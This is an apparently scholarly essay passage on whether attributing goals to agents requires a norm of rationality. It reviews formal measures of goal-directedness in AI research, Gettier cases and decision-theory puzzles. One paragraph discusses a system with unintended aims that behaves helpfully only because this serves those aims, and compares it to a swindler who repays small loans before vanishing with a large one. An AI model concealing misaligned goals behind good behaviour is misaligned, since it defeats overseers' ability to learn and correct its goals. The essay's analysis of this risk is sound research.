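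Any goal fits the behaviour. Someone could say that the agent wants to visit Peru and that its planner produces left turns whatever its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof is trivial. More surprisingly, they show that the usual remedy, choosing the simplest explanation, fails. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A program for any of the three explanations in the table needs only that information and a few extra instructions, so each is nearly as short as possible. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the length.

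For a human being, the explanation we would accept is probably much longer. People who have just thought about a large number will often pay more for something, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also concede that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and that a sufficiently strange language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Neither concession weakens the argument much, because the only reason to choose such a language is that it gives the answer one already wanted.

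Davidson argued that an interpreter who gives up charity can save any translation by adjusting the beliefs she attributes to the speaker. In both his argument and Armstrong and Mindermann's, an observer sees only the joint effect of two unknowns, and can suppose whatever she likes about one if she adjusts the other to match. Armstrong and Mindermann strengthen the argument by assuming the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so nobody can reply that she should gather more evidence. They strengthen it further by arguing that interpreters can't replace charity with a preference for simplicity.

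### Whether the missing assumption has to be rationality

Observers evidently do choose between such explanations, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is misleading, because finding out that a man wants to collect bus tickets doesn't show that he ought to have them. The assumptions are about which goals are likely and how people tend to pursue them, and both could be ordinary facts about human beings.

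The missing assumption in the theorem need not be that the agent is rational. An observer who knew that an agent always did the opposite of what would serve its goals could still work out those goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that AI researchers who infer goals from behaviour need what the paper calls a behavioural model, an account of how an agent's goals produce its actions. Real agents rarely fit these models exactly, so researchers have to ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong answer or a badly wrong one. The model needs to be accurate, so assuming rationality helps only to the extent that agents are in fact rational.

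One way to find an accurate model of an agent is to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with him, have inferred from his confidence that he holds the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, we could check how it decides. If it works out its probability of winning from the cards and calls when that probability is above a half, it wants the money. If it works out the probability from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, it wants him to win.

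The paper warns that its reading of the program depends on labels such as "cards" and "probability of winning" meaning what they seem to mean, and that neurons have no labels. Someone who looked inside a human Alice would first have to find out which states of her brain represent the cards. This is Fodor's problem again, and Davidson would say the solution depends on what Alice infers from those states.

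An engineer could settle part of the question by looking inside the agent that always turns left. If she finds a steering wheel jammed to the left, she can conclude that the turns serve no goal. If she finds a device that works out where each turn leads, scores each destination and compares the scores, the agent is choosing. In either case, she has identified a fixed habit or ruled one out without assuming that anything is rational.

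The engineer will find it harder to distinguish an agent that wants to go left from one that wants to go right and does the opposite. Suppose the device always picks the destination with the lower number. She might call the numbers rewards and conclude that the agent is perverse. But a satellite navigation system also picks the route with the lowest number, and nobody thinks it perverse, because the number stands for minutes. She has to decide whether the agent's numbers measure how much it wants a destination or how much it wants to avoid it, and the obvious way is to see which destinations the numbers lead it to seek. By that test, an agent that always goes left wants to go left, and the perverse agent in the table is the rational one, misleadingly described.

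This test does assume some rationality, since it relies on the principle that a state which always steers an agent away from something is not a desire for it. But the principle is much weaker than a demand for consistent beliefs or transitive preferences, and it is more like the requirement that a triangle have three sides than like advice about how to act. It also allows people to act against their desires. A man who keeps turning left at one particular corner might still want to go right if he asks for directions to places on the right, looks pleased when he reaches them and curses himself for taking the wrong turning again. We can say that he acts against his desire at the corner because he acts on it elsewhere.

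## Whether formal measures of agency do without the norm

AI researchers have tried to replace judgements like this one by calculating how far a system pursues a goal from a record of what it does. If they could do that without deciding what the system ought to do, agency would look much more like a physical quantity such as temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such calculation needs some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. The researchers who have proposed measures all assume some kind of optimal choice, and that assumption might introduce a norm of rationality.

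### What a system does and what it would do

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into one of two competing hypotheses about a system's behaviour. The system is either a device, which responds to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, or an agent, which does whatever best serves its goal. The observer starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, calculates how probable the behaviour is under each, and updates by Bayes's rule.

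They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation starts from the triangle's path, a set of possible rules and a set of possible goals. A device's rule could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, and made a best available move towards it with probability 1 − ε. This definition of an agent relies on optimality, because the observer has to know the best moves from every square. But she gives equal weight to every value of ε from 0 to 1, so an agent can make many mistakes.

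When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. It counted as a device when it ran in circles or turned at every wall. When it set off for one balloon and then switched to another, it clearly counted as an agent if the agent hypothesis allowed its goal to change, and as a device otherwise.

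The result therefore depends on what the observer considers. Someone might say that the triangle turning at walls wanted to avoid them, but the list of goals didn't include that one. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything that was trying to. They proposed that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

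In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It goes the way it chose three times in four, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, and if it heads left, 30%. An experimenter can put the cheese mostly on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left in either case. To find out whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about its position, the experimenter can make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

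The calculation takes the results of many such experiments, on variables the researcher has chosen, and produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram will be correct if, among other things, every agent makes the best possible choice in every altered world. But an agent can pass the experiments without choosing well, because they only detect whether its behaviour changes. A mouse that always took the worse path would pass, since it would also switch paths when the cheese moved.

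Control accounts identify a system's goal by disturbing the system and seeing what it corrects. Kenton and colleagues instead consider changing what the system's actions do and ask whether it would adapt. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder, so it isn't an agent on this account. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a finished AI program, which may no longer adapt, and the training that produced it.

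### One mouse and two paths

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They call behaviour goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict it by supposing that the system is optimizing some utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. She needs to know the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation. She also needs a candidate for U and a way to try out other policies in the same surroundings. For a single choice among n options, the score is:

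MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × U(d, s))

Here π is the system's actual policy, s is the situation, d is the option the system takes, and E is the average over what the system actually does. U(d, s) is the expected utility of taking d in s. The second line describes an imaginary chooser who favours options with higher utility. If β is zero, he picks at random, and as β grows he picks the best option more reliably, so optimality is one end of the scale for β. For any level of success, this chooser is otherwise as random as possible, which is why the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer finds the β that best predicts the system's choices and works out how much better that prediction is than one that treats all options as equally likely.

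Suppose a mouse sees cheese at the end of one of two paths and takes that path 90% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction has a β of about 1.10, which also gives the cheese path a probability of 90%. The average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did is:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

A coin toss would have scored ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the mouse takes the cheese path on nine runs out of ten, those runs are about forty times as probable on the best prediction as on coin tosses. The last column of the table gives a variant that takes account of direction:

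| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | Score | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and they meant the score to show how unlikely it is that the system does as well or as badly on U by accident. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse on U than random choice would.

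Without the sign, the measure shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse wants it. Using the sign to settle this relies on the same weak principle of rationality that an engineer needs for an agent that always turns left, that a system that reliably steers away from something doesn't have it as a goal. Orseau and colleagues' calculation has a similar gap. When only two moves are available and one is better, an agent that always makes the worse move fits their hypothesis as well as one that always makes the better move, because ε can be 1.

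The score also depends heavily on which outcomes U is about. An agent that turns left at every junction gets the highest possible score for the goal of turning left, and so does a car with jammed steering. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on goals that concern only its text output would be uninformative. Kenton and colleagues' test handles the steering example better. If somebody swapped the places the roads lead to, a driver who wanted to reach one of them would turn right, but the jammed car would still turn left.

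### Allowing for ability

A mouse might take the wrong path because it has a poor sense of smell, and a low score would then reflect its nose and not its lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

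Researchers gave language models simulated building tasks, such as making the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to measure single blocks, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is one-half because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice. A score below zero means the model did worse than random choice, and a score above one means the researchers underestimated its ability.

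The denominator is an optimum, but only the best that this particular system could do. This resembles the soft line Stich described, on which an observer starts from the ideal and allows for a creature's limits. Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below one on at least some tasks. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

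The models came out in roughly the same order on four different tasks. For most of them, the order also matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Regnault looked for this kind of agreement among his thermometers, and it is some evidence that the researchers were measuring one thing. But every test involved blocks, and the method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. They also measured only the pursuit of the goal they had set. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, which its training could have encouraged.

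### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse in the maze:

- The maze contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so nothing it could do would be better than what it does.
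- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.
- Two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a bad nose.

MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer to the first three. In each case nothing the system can do affects U, so U predicts its behaviour no better than chance, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means only that the observer has found no evidence of a goal. A mouse could have a goal that this maze gives it no way to show. Everitt and colleagues' formula would give zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

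The two mice pose a more practical problem. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything around a system as events, even other agents that are trying to predict what it will do. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents, but their proof assumes that each responds optimally to all the others. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions the mice have to make. This is a serious limit, but a quantity can be real and still be hard to calculate. The masses of three bodies don't depend on the observer, even though physicists can rarely work out exactly how the bodies will move under one another's gravity.

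The more important objection is that a formal measure compares only the goals someone has thought to include, so it doesn't determine how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now or to keep it from the other mouse. An experimenter can test some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but she has to choose which to test, and no experiment can distinguish two descriptions that always apply together. The same difficulty made it unclear whether a frog's state is for catching flies or small dark things.

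Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect researchers to solve this by examining a system's internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that very different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. That is plausible, but they concede that the programs they used may have been inadequate. Sorting points into two groups is also a very minimal example of having a goal.

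They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They still think the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their conclusion is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because once somebody has specified the model, how well it fits the mouse depends on the mouse. Dennett said much the same about the patterns in the Game of Life.

### When the fit breaks down

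A goal that fits an agent's past behaviour may not fit what the agent does later. Suppose a swindler repays several small loans promptly and then disappears with a large one. Until he disappears, his behaviour perfectly fits the goal of paying his debts. A score calculated from the small loans would describe the repayments accurately but wouldn't explain why he made them, and the lender would have needed that explanation to see the danger.

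*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this worry to AI. A system with aims its developers didn't intend may still behave helpfully because helpfulness serves those aims. On this view, the more capable a system is, the less researchers can learn about its goals from its good behaviour, so they should also study what it represents internally. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so lead into different surroundings.

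Defenders of the intentional stance can answer that a goal has to predict behaviour in new situations too. Kenton and colleagues' experiments partly test this, because they show what a system would do if the world were different. But a lender who tested the swindler with a hundred small loans would learn nothing about the large one. To have reason to expect the fit to continue, an observer needs some idea of what produces it. This objection counts against treating a score as all there is to having a goal. It does not support the view that goals are normative, since a weather forecaster who relies on past correlations has the same problem.

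### Whether dependence on a frame is a norm

Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to have several properties, including normativity and adaptivity, but they expect their conclusion to hold under other definitions. One of their examples is the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of it illustrates how a frame can matter, since they find no agent when they consider the device alone but do find one when they include the people who designed it.

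A property can depend on a frame without being normative. A train passenger can be at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, but neither speed implies anything about how fast she ought to move. Conversely, normative claims are not always meant to be relative to a frame. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong usually thinks it is wrong from every point of view. Abel and colleagues' starting definition does mention normativity. If that means only that a system can succeed or fail by some standard of its own, as a tapeworm's hooks can, then applying the definition means describing the system relative to that standard, which doesn't require endorsing it.

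Dependence on a frame is a greater threat to the principle of single value. Physicists aren't troubled that speed is relative, because a simple rule converts a speed in one frame into a speed in another. None of the four proposals supplies a comparable rule for agency. Suppose an observer is told that the triangle on the grid is a device if it can't change its mind and an agent if it can. She has two answers and no way to convert one into the other. She might choose the frame that is more useful to her, and usefulness is a kind of norm. But that norm would apply to observers, like Regnault's judgement about when his thermometers agreed well enough, and not to the triangle.

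### A norm or a statistic

Matt MacDermott, who worked on two of these measures, had earlier divided research on agents into two branches in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023). The normative branch studies how an ideal agent would reason, in the hope of learning how to build one. The descriptive branch studies the agents that people actually come across. Its most ambitious aim is to identify an agent's goals from a description that doesn't mention agency, such as a squirrel's goals from a model of its cells. MacDermott put *Discovering Agents* in the descriptive branch. In a comment on the post, he compared the normative task to building a perfect chess program and the descriptive task to summarizing how a given program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules.

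The chess comparison doesn't quite fit measures of goals. Someone who didn't know the rules could record which moves a program tends to make, but to say that it plays to win, she would have to know which moves help to win. The descriptive branch therefore depends on the normative one for its idea of a good move. MacDermott treats it as an open question how close real agents come to the ideals, which would make no sense if being an agent meant matching them.

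Borrowing an ideal in this way doesn't introduce an "ought". In all four proposals, the optimal action is the one that maximizes some quantity, whatever that quantity is. A criminologist could let U be the value of stolen goods and find that it accurately predicts which houses a burglar breaks into. She would have learned something about the burglar, but not that he has any reason to break into them. So "well predicted as optimizing U" is a statistic about how closely his behavior matches a model's predictions. In Schroeder's terms, the criminologist uses the categories of rationality but leaves out whatever gives them authority.

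MacDermott and colleagues' experiments support this reading. They applied their measure to perfect play on a small grid where a player has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Perfect play scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares. With the larger goal, more ways of moving did well, so success was weaker evidence that the player was aiming at the goal. A mark for rationality would have been the same both times. Everitt and colleagues' score looks more like such a mark, since it reflects how fully a model uses its abilities. But a model that helped half-heartedly to plan a robbery would also score below one, and nobody would think that it ought to try harder.

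Some researchers do include the norm in their definition of agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, follow Davidson and require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable, where rational action is "normatively coherent". Their simulated agents choose whatever minimizes expected free energy, which combines how far the agent expects to fall short of what it prefers with how much it expects to learn. Such an agent always optimizes this quantity, so Wilson and colleagues attribute any odd behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model of the world. Its decision rule therefore can't be irrational. The rationality requirement is just part of the definition of an agent, and the word "normatively" adds nothing to the mathematics.

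The other measures are partly consistent with Davidson's view. If a mouse wants cheese but pursues it in a thoroughly muddled way, U will predict its movements no better than chance, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure will detect no goal. Davidson would also say that nothing justifies ascribing one. But he thought an interpreter has to assume rationality before she begins, whereas in these calculations rationality is a hypothesis that can be rejected in favour of a rival.

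Davidson could reply that a researcher had to interpret the mouse's behaviour before calculating anything, by deciding that the mouse sees the cheese and that taking the left path counts as one action. Kenton and colleagues' test also requires the mouse to be aware that the cheese has moved, since a mouse that hasn't noticed will keep heading right however much it wants cheese. The test for a goal therefore depends on a view about what the mouse believes.

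Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about the reverse inference, from known goals to beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to cure patients and has to choose between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter gradually makes the condition more common and notes when the agent switches treatments, which lets her work out how effective the agent thinks each treatment is. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all problems of a certain kind, if an agent chooses nearly optimally under every such change, its choices reveal an approximate model of how its world works. But Levine adds that behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, just as Davidson's anthropologist couldn't work out both meaning and belief without an assumption.

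Kenton and colleagues suggest giving the mouse repeated trials so that it can learn where the cheese is. If, after a hundred trials, it still goes right, the experimenter has to decide whether it doesn't want the cheese or hasn't learned where it is. She can decide this without a norm if she knows from other experiments how quickly mice learn. If nobody had studied the creature before, she would probably have to ask what a sensible creature would have noticed by then.

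## Why knowledge and rationality have resisted definition

An experimenter who asks what a sensible creature would have noticed has to rely on her own idea of good sense, because no definition of "rational" is generally accepted. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of "knows" either. These two failures are the main evidence that normative concepts are hard to define precisely. But the attempts failed in different ways, and some of the causes may have nothing to do with norms.

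### Justified true belief

On the best-known definition, a person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but he didn't know. Philosophers often call the three-part definition the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls this tradition a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled the definition out were mostly its critics.

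The American philosopher Edmund Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

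One obvious repair is to add that S must not have inferred P from anything false. Smith fails this condition because he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But suppose that James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that looks exactly like a dog, and a real dog is lying out of sight in the field a few feet away from it. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified. He doesn't seem to have inferred it from anything, since he just looked, but he still doesn't know that there is a dog in the field.

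Robert Nozick proposed a different condition in 1981, that S would not have believed P if P had been false. This correctly implies that James doesn't know there is a dog, since he would have believed there was one even if the robot had been alone in the field. It does worse with Henry, who is driving through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. Most philosophers think he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. In Saul Kripke's version, the façades are all green and the real barn is red, though Henry doesn't know that the colour means anything. If there had been no red barn, Henry would not have believed there was one. Nozick's condition therefore allows him to know that he sees a red barn, but not that he sees a barn.

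Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that repairs like these were bound to fail. If the extra condition doesn't guarantee truth, someone can meet it and have a justified belief that is false. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, believes her husband is in the living room because she sees his lookalike brother there. If her husband is also in the room, but out of her sight, her belief is true by luck, and she still doesn't know that he is there.

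Ruling out luck altogether would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude some real knowledge. A woman who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle is lucky to learn what is in it, but she still knows what she has read. Another popular condition is that the believer could not easily have been wrong. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that condition, but he thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether they meet it. If so, the condition can't be part of a definition of knowledge.

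### Williamson's conclusion

In *A State of Mind*, Williamson (2000) concluded that nobody should expect to define "knows" in terms of more basic concepts. Philosophers had assumed that, since knowledge requires true belief, adding some further condition to true belief must give knowledge. Williamson compares knowledge with the colour red. Anything red must be coloured, but nothing we could add to "coloured" would give us "red", except "red" itself.

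He also points out that some concepts must lack definitions, or defining would never end, and that philosophers have had no more success defining "means" and "causes". People also care a great deal about whether they know things, which would be odd if knowing were a long list of conditions that philosophers had added to handle counterexamples about robots and barns.

Another of Williamson's arguments, which is more controversial, starts from the premise that knowing is purely a state of mind. Truth isn't mental, so a concept that has truth as one of its parts can't be the concept of knowing. Anyone who thinks that knowing is partly a fact about the world outside the mind will reject the premise. Williamson also concedes that his view doesn't strictly rule out a set of conditions that all knowers and nobody else would meet. The comparison with "red" shows only that there may be no missing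 ingredient. The failure of so many people to find one is the strongest evidence that there isn't one.

Williamson describes knowledge as the most general state of mind that a person can have only towards truths, though he does not claim that this defines it. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing, much as being red and being green are ways of being coloured.

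### A logic that leaves the definition open

A year before Gettier's paper, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had made part of the concept exact in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He began with the idea that what a person knows rules out some ways the world might be and leaves others open. Logicians call these ways possible worlds, and write "a knows that p" as Kₐp. On the usual rule:

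Kₐp is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with the information a has in w.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear the yard but can't see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, two worlds are left, one with a hen alone and one with a hen and a dog. Both contain a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

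The rule implies that people know everything that follows logically from what they know, which logicians call the problem of logical omniscience. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world in which p is true. So if p is true in all the worlds that Zoe's information leaves open, q is too, and she knows q. Under this rule, a person who knows the axioms of geometry knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved.

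Hintikka acknowledged that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". At first he suggested that the logic describes what a person could defend given what she knows, whether or not she has thought of it. He later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that she hasn't noticed. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on logical omniscience*, argues that both responses fail. Computer scientists distinguish implicit knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what a person knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires her to be aware of the proposition. This solves the problem for explicit knowledge, but only by adding awareness as a further notion.

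Even without this problem, Hintikka's logic would not define knowledge. Hendricks and Symons (2006) point out in *Where's the Bridge?* that deciding which scenarios are compatible with what someone knows is the same problem as defining knowledge. For example, in one possible world Smith gets the job and his pockets are empty. If his information leaves that world open, he doesn't know that the successful man has ten coins. But if we count every possibility that a person's evidence can't strictly exclude, hardly anybody knows anything. We can use the logic to work out the consequences of either choice, but not to decide between them. Physicists would have been in the same position if they had known that two things as warm as a third are as warm as each other, but had no thermometer.

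### Allais's choices

Theories of rational choice are much more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing view is that people ought to maximize expected utility. Anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as doing so. The article lists four serious challenges to the claim that expected utility maximization covers all rational preferences, including aversion to risk.

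The French economist Maurice Allais raised that challenge in 1953. The axiom he attacked, called independence, implies that if two gambles have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect which gamble a person prefers. Imagine a lottery with a hundred tickets, in which a person chooses first between A and B and then, separately, between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
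|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because its prize is five times as big and a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance. But A and B give the same result if one of the last 89 tickets is drawn, and so do C and D. For the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. By independence, someone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

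No utilities can justify choosing both A and D. If u(1) is the utility of a million dollars, and so on, a person who prefers A to B must have:

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

A person who prefers D to C must have exactly the reverse:

0.11 × u(1) < 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made a version of independence one of his axioms, at first preferred A and D. When he thought of the options as lottery tickets, he decided this was a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought it was no mistake, since a prudent person may care about certainty as well as averages. Lara Buchak has since developed an exact theory on which a rational person may give extra weight to worse outcomes, and so may choose A and D.

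One can defend the choices and keep the axiom by arguing that "nothing" isn't the same outcome in both rows. Someone who picks B and wins nothing has given up a guaranteed million, which is worse than winning nothing with D. In the same way, "home" can name two different options for someone choosing a holiday. Redescribing the outcomes is reasonable here, but if people could always do it, no choices would violate independence. Somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes it makes sense to care about, and the axioms don't settle that.

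### Newcomb's two boxes

People who agree about expected utility may still disagree about how to calculate it. In a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick published in 1969, a woman sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either a million dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what she will do. He put the million in the closed box only if he expected her to leave the open one.

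Evidential decision theorists tell her to treat her choice as evidence about what is in the box. They calculate:

- Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theorists tell her to consider only what her choice can bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't. If the probability that it is there is q, they calculate:

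- Closed box only: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever q is, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. They also offer a case in which their advice seems better. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it wouldn't make him any healthier, so he might as well smoke. Some evidential theorists answer that he already has evidence of the gene once he notices how much he likes cigarettes, and that he learns nothing more from smoking.

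Evidential and causal decision theory are both mathematically exact, and they give the same advice about nearly all everyday choices. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, even though their defenders agree about the boxes, the money and the predictor's record. It is hard to see what further fact or calculation could settle the disagreement.

### Grue

A theory of rationality also has to cover what people should believe. Carnap hoped to do for evidence what logicians had done for proof, by finding a formula that would show how strongly a set of observations supports a hypothesis. Instead he found a whole family of formulas, which he published in 1952. If s of the n marbles drawn from a bag were red, and marbles come in k colours, the probability that the next one will be red is:

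(s + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ fixes how slowly a person should give up the initial assumption that all the colours are equally likely. Suppose there are two colours and eight of the first ten marbles were red. The probability that the next marble is red is 80% if λ is 0, 75% if λ is 2, and 65% if λ is 10. Logic alone doesn't determine λ, and Carnap came to accept that people have some choice in setting it.

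Nelson Goodman raised a deeper problem, best known from his *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these past cases support the prediction that an emerald first examined after 2050 will be green, they seem to support equally well the prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

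Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word artificial, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue", with green and blue exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for her the definition of "green" would mention a date.

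Goodman's own solution was to rely on the words people have used most in past predictions, so "green" is better partly because of its history. Carnap wanted to start from purely qualitative properties, but then he needed a way to recognize them that didn't depend on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann faced a similar problem when they measured an explanation's simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Few philosophers now expect to find a rule of good inductive reasoning that depends only on the form of the sentences.

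### Four explanations

Normativity is the most natural explanation of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, because the two sides disagree about what to do and would continue to disagree even if someone opened the box. It also fits the dispute between Savage and Allais. It doesn't seem to explain the failure to define knowledge, even though "know", as Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of*, is the word people use most often to evaluate one another's beliefs. Readers of Gettier's story don't think that Smith reasoned badly. He lacks the right connection between his belief and the fact that makes it true. Philosophers trying to define causation face the same cycle of counterexamples and repairs, even though nothing follows about what ought to happen from the fact that a spark caused a fire.

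Williamson also doubts that being normative sets knowledge apart. He argues that if "know" and "rational" are normative terms, then so is "believe", because nobody can believe something without some minimal ability to deal rationally with it. Davidson would agree. So anyone who thinks knowledge is hard to define because it is normative should expect belief to be hard to define too.

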